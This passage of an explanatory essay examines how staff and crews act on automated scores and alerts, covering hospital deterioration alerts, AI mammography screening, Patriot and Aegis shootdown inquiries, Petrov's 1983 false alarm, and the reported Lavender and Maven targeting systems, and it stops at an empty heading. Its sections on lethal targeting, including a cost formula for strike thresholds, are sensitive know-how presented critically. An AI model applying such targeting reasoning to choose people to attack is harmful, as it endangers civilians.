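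A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is hardly different from one whose score peaks at 65.1, but only the second triggers an alert. Without alerts, the rate of emergencies should rise smoothly with the score. If it drops suddenly at 65, the alert is the likely cause. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) applied this method, called regression discontinuity, to 963 patients whose highest scores were within 7 points of the cut-off. They fitted one line to patients below 65 and another to those above, then measured the gap between the lines at 65.

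Patients just above the cut-off were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response team, move to intensive care or have a cardiac arrest than those just below it. The margin of error ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the effect could be very large or almost nothing. When the researchers included patients whose scores were more than 9 points from the cut-off, the margin included zero. They found no clear effect on deaths, which fell by an estimated 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of about 6 points either way.

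The method depends on patients just above and just below the threshold being alike. Gallo and colleagues found no sudden change at 65 in age, other illnesses or the timing of the highest score, and no sign that anyone had altered scores to move them across the threshold. They also found no significant gap at 65 among patients whose scores staff never saw. These checks make the alert a more convincing explanation than it would be in an ordinary before-and-after comparison.

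The result applies only to patients with scores near 65. A patient who scores 90 may be so obviously ill that an alert adds nothing, and one who scores 30 may have little to gain. Calling a response team and moving a patient to intensive care are also staff decisions, so the meeting may have changed how staff handled patients without making the patients healthier.

The study evaluated the alert and the meeting together, so its results don't separate their effects. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison covering 362,926 patient encounters, the Deterioration Index did worse than NEWS, a score that a nurse can work out by hand. At their high-risk thresholds, the index typically gave one hour's warning and NEWS gave eight. A better score might help patients more, or any benefit may have come mainly from the structured discussion.

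*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports on a trial in which 2,906 ward patients triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of them within 24 hours. Of these patients, 1.06% later had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest. The researchers adjusted for known differences between the groups, but staff had chosen whom to reassess, and they may have skipped patients they thought they could not help. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, might also have counted as not reassessed. The trial is therefore weak evidence that responding halved the risk, though it is useful evidence that staff did not respond to about half the alerts.

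### Scores that direct radiologists' attention

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. Screening services can use an AI score to decide how much of the radiologists' attention each mammogram gets, rather than which women to call back. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, one radiologist read mammograms that the AI program Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

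The radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Finding more cancers does not by itself show a benefit, because some of them might never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

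HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Each group had about 53,000 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, so these rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, and it did, but it was too small to establish that AI-supported reading was better on this measure.

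Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to about 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity counts cancers found at screening as successes whether or not finding them helped. The AI group had about 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women and only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The rest of the extra cancers might have appeared at a later screening, or never. The European panel thinks finding most of them was a real benefit, because they were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up can show how many deaths the earlier detection prevents.

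The trial tested the marks and the reading rule together, so it cannot separate their effects. Its cut-off may also mean something different when the software changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The share of screen-detected cancers that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%, so under the Swedish rule more than half of the women with these cancers would have had only one reader.

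Germany's PRAIM study used a program, Vara MG, with two cut-offs. The program tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal in the radiologist's worklist. If the radiologist judged one of the most suspicious mammograms harmless, a "safety net" warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to confirm or change the decision. The program showed nothing for mammograms in between. The developers set the cut-offs on older German mammograms so that about 60% would get the normal tag and 1.5% would trigger the safety net.

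Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 women, 260,739 of whom had at least one reader using the AI. The safety net worked as follows:

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Score above the safety-net cut-off | 3,959 |
| Radiologist saw nothing suspicious, so the warning appeared | 2,233 |
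| Radiologist changed the decision | 1,077 |
| Called back for more tests | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the warnings, although only about 9% of all the warnings led to a cancer diagnosis. Unlike the Copenhagen alert, these warnings required a response and pointed to something the radiologists could check.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same number of women. The estimate depends on a large correction, before which the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The correction was needed because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram. Some used it for images already tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the harder ones, so the comparison group contained more cancers to find.

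The 204 cancers found through the safety net provide a partial check on the corrected figure. They amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the estimated gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but a second reader might have caught some of them. Much of the gain came from cancers still confined to the milk ducts, whose detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Some of these would never have become dangerous.

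Radiologists read mammograms faster when the program tagged them normal. Their median time was 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms with neither a tag nor a warning. They still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged mammograms in the AI group, so they had not stopped looking. Nobody yet knows how many cancers both the program and the radiologists missed, or whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 warnings. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine the rejected warnings after two to three years of follow-up.

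### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

A software fault at an American child-protection hotline gave researchers an unusual chance to see whether staff reject the outputs they should. Workers there used a program that displayed a risk score to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect needed a closer look. Some of the scores were wrong because the program had miscalculated information about earlier contact with child-welfare services.

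*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the program influenced the workers' decisions, but that they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out in a summary of the study that the workers could look up the correct history in the agency's own records. They could therefore notice that the score did not fit the family's file without knowing that the program was faulty.

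In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the radiologists who missed cancers that a commercial program also missed had no such second source, because they judged the same images as the program. That may explain much of the difference, although the two studies also differ in task and kind of error.

The hotline study has the advantage of real errors in real cases, which staff did not know anyone would later examine. But the fault did not affect cases at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed in other ways from those with correct ones. Workers agreed less often with wrong scores, but this does not mean that they caught most of them or that the children were safer as a result. A miscalculated history is also easier to catch than most errors, because the correct version was already on file.

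## Accident inquiries in air defence and missile warning

The hotline workers could check a doubtful score against the agency's own records, but an air-defence crew may have a minute to decide and little to check a reading against except more output from the same system. Official inquiries into crews' mistakes can sometimes compare what a system displayed with what people believed they saw.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

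Patriot is an American system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its software tracks objects on radar, classifies each one and shows the crew the matching symbol. Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar, coming directly towards them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The object was a British Tornado jet returning to base, and both crew members died.

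The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board of inquiry's findings. The software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. In effect, the system had a loose threshold, and the crew could not tell how loose it was from a symbol that showed only a category.

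The crew's main check, identification friend or foe (IFF), was also weaker than it looked. IFF equipment sends a radio signal to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft replies with a code. The Tornado did not reply, and the software had already counted that as a sign of a hostile missile. A crew who took the missing reply as separate confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not indicate. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, but those codes would not have helped if the Tornado's equipment had failed completely.

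The crew lacked other information because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

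*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* lists the Patriot shootdowns among the cases in which automation bias was implicated. The label partly fits the Tornado case, since the crew gave the symbol more weight than it deserved. But they had followed their training and the rules of engagement, and the board named eight contributory factors without ranking them, including the classification criteria, the Tornado's IFF and the planning of flight routes. The board called the crew "fully trained", while a separate US Central Command report, according to FlightGlobal, called them "newly trained". Both descriptions can be true, but the second makes inexperience a more plausible explanation.

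### An order to get ready

A second Patriot shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18 in early April, killed the pilot. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives the fullest account. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of the human factors in the accidents. After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept their launchers on standby to give themselves a second look before the system fired. The precaution failed in four steps:

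1. A Patriot radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference.
2. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. The interceptor carried its own seeker. It found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

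According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. If so, automation bias explains why the director took the false missile seriously, but the launcher fired because of a mode error, in which a person loses track of what a machine will do next. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. He had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992, so he knew the problem well but also had reason to see the accidents as proof that he was right.

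### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The same trust in Patriot's software also gave good results. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Coalition aircraft meanwhile flew about 41,000 missions.

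Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war (82%) were against real missiles, and the other two shot down friendly aircraft. That is about one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,000 flights. If the software had marked one flight in 1,000 as a missile, crews would have seen 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The published summary does not give the number of false symbols that crews saw and rightly ignored, so readers cannot calculate from it how often the crews' trust was justified.

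The Defense Science Board found that a largely automatic system suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also blamed IFF, which had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and weak links between air-defence systems. It conceded that it often had too little data to establish exact causes. The *Twenty-First Report* of the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee lists difficulty in obtaining American technical data in a usable format among the reasons for the British inquiry's delay.

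After the second shootdown, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to wait for authorisation. No more ballistic missiles came during the war, so there is no evidence from it of what harm the stricter rule might have done.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and fired about seven minutes after detecting the airliner. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons-control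 system. The tapes recorded the airliner's course and altitude and what many of the operators did at their consoles, but could not show what the captain and his two senior advisers had selected on theirs.

The crew's first error was misidentifying the aircraft. An operator selected the airliner as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds his IFF device kept receiving signals from the area around the airport, which the Iranian air force also used. It picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground whose signal the weather carried unusually far. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague typed that label onto the large screen in front of the captain. Aegis never linked the military code to the airliner. It recorded only the airliner's civilian code, which Iranian military aircraft sometimes used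 as well.

The second error concerned altitude. The airliner climbed throughout its flight, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitudes that crew members later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles | about 11,000 feet | 7,700 and 11,000 feet |
| 10 nautical miles (launch) | 12,950 feet | from 6,000 to 10,000 feet |
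| 8 nautical miles (impact) | 13,500 feet | 7,000 and 7,800 feet |

The large screen could not show altitude as it changed, so people had to read it from small displays at their own consoles. The sailor who most insistently reported that the aircraft was descending had a display that would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed on the reports without checking his own display, and testified that he "had no reason to doubt them".

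Fogarty's team suggested two explanations. One was "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress distorts new information to fit what they already believe. The other was that the sailor read out the distance, which was falling, and either he or his listeners took it for altitude.

Cox (2018) offers a third explanation in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the system had given the old number to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The tapes give this some support. An operator briefly selected 4474 and saw an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 to 450 knots that some crew members remembered. The airliner was flying at about 380 knots. The investigation ruled out a mix-up in the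 data link, but its published finding concerned duplicates of 4131, so it does not clearly exclude confusion over the old number.

Some of the crew may have been remembering events from after the launch. Several people recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the investigators found was the airliner's actual altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Such memories cannot explain reports of a descent before the captain fired, and the investigation never fully reconciled those reports with the tapes.

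### Whether "automation bias" is the right name

The crew's error about altitude was close to the opposite of automation bias, because the system had the correct altitude and people believed one another instead. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's information alone. "Automation neglect" fits somewhat better, but it implies that people saw the output and discounted it, and some of them may never have looked. If Cox is right about the track number, someone read the output correctly but applied it to the wrong aircraft.

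The misidentification is a better example of automation bias, since the crew relied on one reading from one device without establishing where the reading came from. Once they believed the aircraft was an F-14, they explained away contrary evidence. An officer who saw it climbing jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain acknowledged him by raising a hand.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, treat the shootdown as a case of bias against automation. They write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the official record contradicts this. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. An operator had first entered the airliner as "unknown – assumed enemy". The crew therefore overlooked evidence on their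 displays rather than overruling an identification made by Aegis.

People outside the Vincennes may have trusted Aegis too much. The admiral who approved the engagement had no live data from the ship, and the US Department of Defense lists his confidence in Aegis among his reasons for approving it. Sailors on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, recognised the contact as a probable airliner. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, the frigate's captain, David Carlson, thought it had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Cox writes that Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture, but the Aegis data in fact matched his assessment.

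Equipment can work as designed and still make a mistake easy. The investigation called the performance of Aegis excellent, and Time summed up the leaked findings in the title *Blaming Men Not Machines*. But the investigation also recommended considering two changes to the equipment: an option to show altitude on the large screen, and an IFF device that automatically followed the selected aircraft.

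### Patriot and Aegis practice

Kahn and colleagues compare how the US Army and Navy ran the two systems, which have similar levels of automation:

| What the system does | Aegis setting | Patriot setting |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a track as friendly, unknown or hostile | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification |
| Picks out threats, and a person fires | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement |
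| Fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement |

In its 2002 guidance, the Army made automatic engagement the default, and critics said its training relied on rote drills. Even in semi-automatic mode, operators sometimes confirmed engagements of misidentified tracks, so requiring a person to fire did not guarantee an independent judgment.

The Navy relied more on people, with several qualified sailors sharing the work of identifying a track. A 1991 training manual warned that IFF equipment might malfunction, but it also said that if time was short and no correct reply came, the crew must assume that the contact was an enemy. A crew who distrusted their equipment could therefore reach the same decision as one who trusted it. The manual appeared three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had been trained.

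The accidents cannot show which approach is safer, because there were only three, spread over 15 years, and the systems had different jobs. In Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles, which leave less time for human judgment than an airliner does.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The best-known case of someone rightly disbelieving a warning is much less well documented. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning satellite system signalled an American missile launch, then several more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre south of Moscow, reported a false alarm. The usual explanation is that the system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames.

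No Soviet inquiry into the incident has become public. General Yury Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, described the false alarm and Petrov's part in it in the 1990s, so neither rests on Petrov's word alone. The details relevant to confidence displays come mainly from Petrov's later interviews. He said the system gave the warning its highest reliability rating. He said he doubted it because a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

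If Petrov remembered the display correctly, "highest reliability" probably meant that the signal had passed the system's internal checks. The probability of an attack also depended on how likely the United States was to start a war with five missiles. Petrov judged that himself, and later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. By the cost formula, reporting a false alarm at even odds was right only if wrongly reporting an attack would have been at least as harmful as missing a real one.

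No public record shows how Soviet leaders would have responded that night if he had passed the warning on as real. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a decision to use nuclear weapons could never have rested on a single source of information. That statement served Russia's interests, but it describes a sensible safeguard.

### Hindsight and selection

People remember Petrov because the warning was false. Had it been real, his reasoning would look like a disastrous failure to trust the system. The Vincennes case has a real counterpart in which similar reasoning proved correct. On 18 April 1988, less than three months before Vincennes shot down the airliner, another American ship, USS Wainwright, fired at an aircraft that ignored repeated warnings and kept approaching. It was an Iranian fighter, and nobody held an inquiry into why the crew had taken its silence as a sign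 of hostility.

Even good records may not supply the right base rate. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, American ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew could reasonably conclude that an aircraft worth challenging was probably military. But an air traffic centre in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July. Neither count gives the figure the captain needed, which was the share of airliners among aircraft that took off from Bandar Abbas during a battle, flew towards his ship and did not answer.

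Reviewers with the same evidence can also disagree about causes. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Crowe thought this unlikely. Crist issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the reports, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew it on Crowe's advice.

The investigation concentrated on the minutes after the airliner took off, when the captain had little time and bad information. Cox begins earlier, with a captain known for aggressive ship-handling who pursued gunboats into Iranian waters. The Navy at first withheld that pursuit from the public. In this account, the captain helped create the time pressure that the investigation treated as an excuse.

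In December 2024 the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, whereas Fogarty had judged the captain of the Vincennes prudent based on the information that captain used. The two standards differ greatly, because the airliner's true altitude was available on consoles throughout the Vincennes's control room.

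## Investigations and testimony on AI-assisted targeting

Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had tapes recorded by the ship's system. No armed force has published a comparable record for the programs that now help choose targets on land, so evidence about their thresholds comes from journalists, monitoring groups and official statements. Official claims are those that a government or armed force made on the record, and documented claims are those that rest on data, demonstrations or publications outsiders can inspect. Many of the most important claims come from unnamed sources, whom readers cannot question.

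### Lavender's scores

Lavender is a program that, according to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported their account for +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The officers described a process with four steps:

1. Developers gave the program information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it learned which features they shared.
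2. The program looked for those features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100.
3. People whose rating passed a cut-off became potential targets. At its longest, the list had about 37,000 names.
4. An officer reviewed each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

The officers also said that the length of the list kept changing because the army changed both its definition of a Hamas operative and the cut-off score. When the army used a broader definition, the program flagged police officers and civil defence workers. One officer said that on days when too few people scored high enough, the army attacked people with lower scores because commanders were demanding more targets.

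A broader definition changes what the score measures, so a rating of 90 can mean something different from one month to the next. If the officers' account is right, the threshold was set to meet the demand for targets, much as some clinics set theirs to match staff capacity. Neither the lower cut-off nor the broader definition would then have been based on a judgment about the harm of killing the wrong person.

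### What the 90% check could show

According to the same officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred of the people it had selected and judged that it had identified about 90% of them correctly. Because the sample contained only selected people, the 90% is a positive predictive value and does not measure how many members of armed groups the program missed. With a sample of 300, the margin of error would be about 3 points either way, so sample size is not the main weakness.

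The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with a list of 37,000. If 90% of those people were members, the list contained 33,300 members and 3,700 others. If 35,000 of Gaza's residents belonged to armed groups, which is in the range of Israeli estimates at the time, Lavender would then have flagged 95% of them and only 0.16% of everyone else. It would have been about 580 times as likely to flag a member as another resident, compared with 18 times for the classifier in the 10,000-case example.

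A program that worked from phone records and social connections might conceivably be right 90% of the time, but other explanations are more likely. The staff may have counted police officers as members, checked the sample at a stricter cut-off, or compared the program's choices with the same intelligence that had produced them. If the cut-off was stricter, the 90% figure does not apply to the longer list. For example, if the first 10,000 names were 90% right and the next 27,000 were only 50% right, the whole list would be 61% right, and 14,500 people would be on it wrongly.

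A 20-second check could not have made up the difference. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Checking the target's sex removes women whom the program selected by mistake. But the officers said the program also selected men who shared a name with a fighter or used a phone that had once belonged to one, and those men would pass the check.

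Two officers said that the army was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior operative. If so, even a planner who accepted that policy should not have used one cut-off for every strike. Suppose the planner values killing a fighter as much as V civilian lives, a strike would kill k bystanders, and the target is a fighter with probability p. The strike is worthwhile on those terms when V × p is at least k + (1 − p), which means p must be at least (k + 1) / (V + 1). With V at 20, the threshold is 5% if no bystanders would die, 52% if ten would, and 95% if 19 would. A 5% threshold would plainly violate the doubt rule in the law of war, and many people would reject the valuation altogether. Even so, under this formula a large expected toll requires much more certainty about the target, which a brief check cannot provide.

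### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian, which had received +972's findings before publication. The IDF made the following points, all of them official claims:

- Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians and uses them as human shields, operating from homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities.
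- The IDF is committed to international law. It strikes only military targets and operatives, follows the rules on proportionality and precautions, and investigates exceptional incidents.
- It uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. Its information systems are tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own directives.
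- The "system" in the Guardian's questions is a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups. It is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack.
- Members of an organised armed group and people directly taking part in hostilities are lawful targets, and the IDF's policy on this did not change during the war.
- Commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm individually for each strike, using the information available beforehand. They do not approve strikes by category or carry out those with excessive expected harm.
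- The IDF tries to reduce civilian harm and chooses munitions to suit the target and its surroundings. Unguided bombs are standard in developed armies, trained pilots release them at a calculated point, and most of the munitions it uses are precision-guided.
- It has no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

The statement and the officers' account contradict each other on whether a program predicted membership of armed groups. Some documented evidence supports the officers. Abraham identifies the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, as the pseudonymous author of a 2021 book that proposed a machine for producing targets. In a talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, the unit's head of data science and AI described using machine learning to find unknown members of a group from known ones. He also said that people made the decisions.

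Both accounts of the review process could be true, because the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. An analyst who spent 20 seconds on a name may have formally complied with a rule requiring independent verification. The IDF released no figures on review times or on how many names analysts rejected, either of which would help settle the matter. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary that compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

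Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by Israel in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully verify the reports without access to the systems. There is fairly good evidence that a program ranking people existed. The reported 90% accuracy rate, 37,000 people marked and 20 seconds spent on each target all depend on unnamed officers. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of their own work, so it can't be treated as an average for the army.

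### What Maven puts on the screen

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for finding objects in drone video. Its best-known product is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, which combines many kinds of intelligence on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the system using public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. Image-recognition programs find possible targets in satellite or drone pictures, and each appears in a yellow box. A user can confirm the program's label, select the target, compare the weapons available and order a strike from the same screen.

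In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson explains that Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the project at the start, wanted users to be able to click a white dot to get coordinates for an attack. Published descriptions also mention blue outlines around friendly forces and around places that must not be attacked, such as schools and hospitals.

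None of these descriptions includes a number, word or colour that shows how sure the program is about a detection. The users may still see one, since a public demonstration need not match the classified system. Several other facts about the display are unknown:

- the score at which a yellow box appears, and whether users can change it
- whether the scores are calibrated, and for which terrain and sensors
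- whether a detection that barely passed the cut-off looks different from a strong one
- how often users reject a box, and whether anyone checks the objects that received none

Defense One (2026) explains that Claude, Anthropic's large language model, was one component of the larger system at US Central Command. According to Manson, such models speed up the steps that lead to a decision but do not find targets in images. A fluent summary from a language model could therefore report a doubtful detection without mentioning the doubt, though no public evidence shows whether this has happened.

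### Sixty per cent, and eighty targets an hour

The most widely quoted test of Maven comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven made correct identifications about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The drop is a case of distribution shift. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia. Manson says the software performed poorly in the first weeks of the war in Ukraine because it was not adapted to snow or tanks. Engineers gathered new images and retrained it overnight. The test figures predate much of the software in use in 2026.

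It is also unclear what the 60% measures. If it is Maven's sensitivity, analysts who look only inside Maven's boxes will confirm 84% of that 60%, or about half of all real objects. Analysts who also search the rest of the picture could find up to 94%, if their mistakes are independent of Maven's. Maven would then be useful as an addition to the analysts' own search but a poor replacement for it. The 60% could instead be the share of boxes that are right, in which case four boxes in ten are wrong and the analyst's main job is to reject them.

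A targeting officer in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps told Bloomberg that he could sign off on about 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." If 60% of the detections were correct and he accepted them all, he would approve 32 wrong ones an hour. But he may have been confirming easy detections, and neither his speed nor the quotation shows how many he rejected. Accepting a detection also comes earlier in the process than ordering a strike.

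CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, though this count does not show how many were correctly identified.

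Independent accounts of accuracy are less favourable. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. He was describing different software, used on small drones, so his estimate is only indirect evidence of Maven's accuracy.

### Strikes that Maven is known to have supported

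The United States rarely discloses whether AI contributed to a particular strike. But in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said publicly that Maven had helped to identify targets for strikes in Iraq. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, reports that these strikes killed up to three civilians and that the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. No published record connects Maven to his death by showing what the system displayed at the place where he was killed.

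Shabibi describes another case from Manson's book about the project. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike that killed two men. A third man, a farm worker named Barakat, lost an arm. He said they had been driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon did not release the results of a second review.

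Maven correctly identified a vehicle, but a program trained to find vehicles could not determine whether the people inside were hostile. In such a case, a confidence figure of 99% would be accurate about the object but could still mislead a commander deciding whether to attack it.

### Airwars' analysis of Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept compared alleged American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when, according to Manson's reporting, Maven arrived there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The last row of the table shows one count divided by the other.

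| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so 35 of the 54 additional deaths would have occurred even if each strike had been no more dangerous than before. Maven may have increased the number of strikes by finding more targets, but policy also contributed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed a rule requiring near certainty that civilians would be safe.

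Chance could also easily produce the change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The counts depend on local reporting from areas that outsiders can rarely visit.

The analysis supports its more cautious conclusion, that the data contain no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. This matters because supporters of the technology had promised greater precision. The analysis cannot show that Maven caused the increase, or that harm would have been lower without it under the same relaxed rules. A proper comparison would separate strikes that used Maven from those that did not, but that information is classified.

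### The Minab school strike

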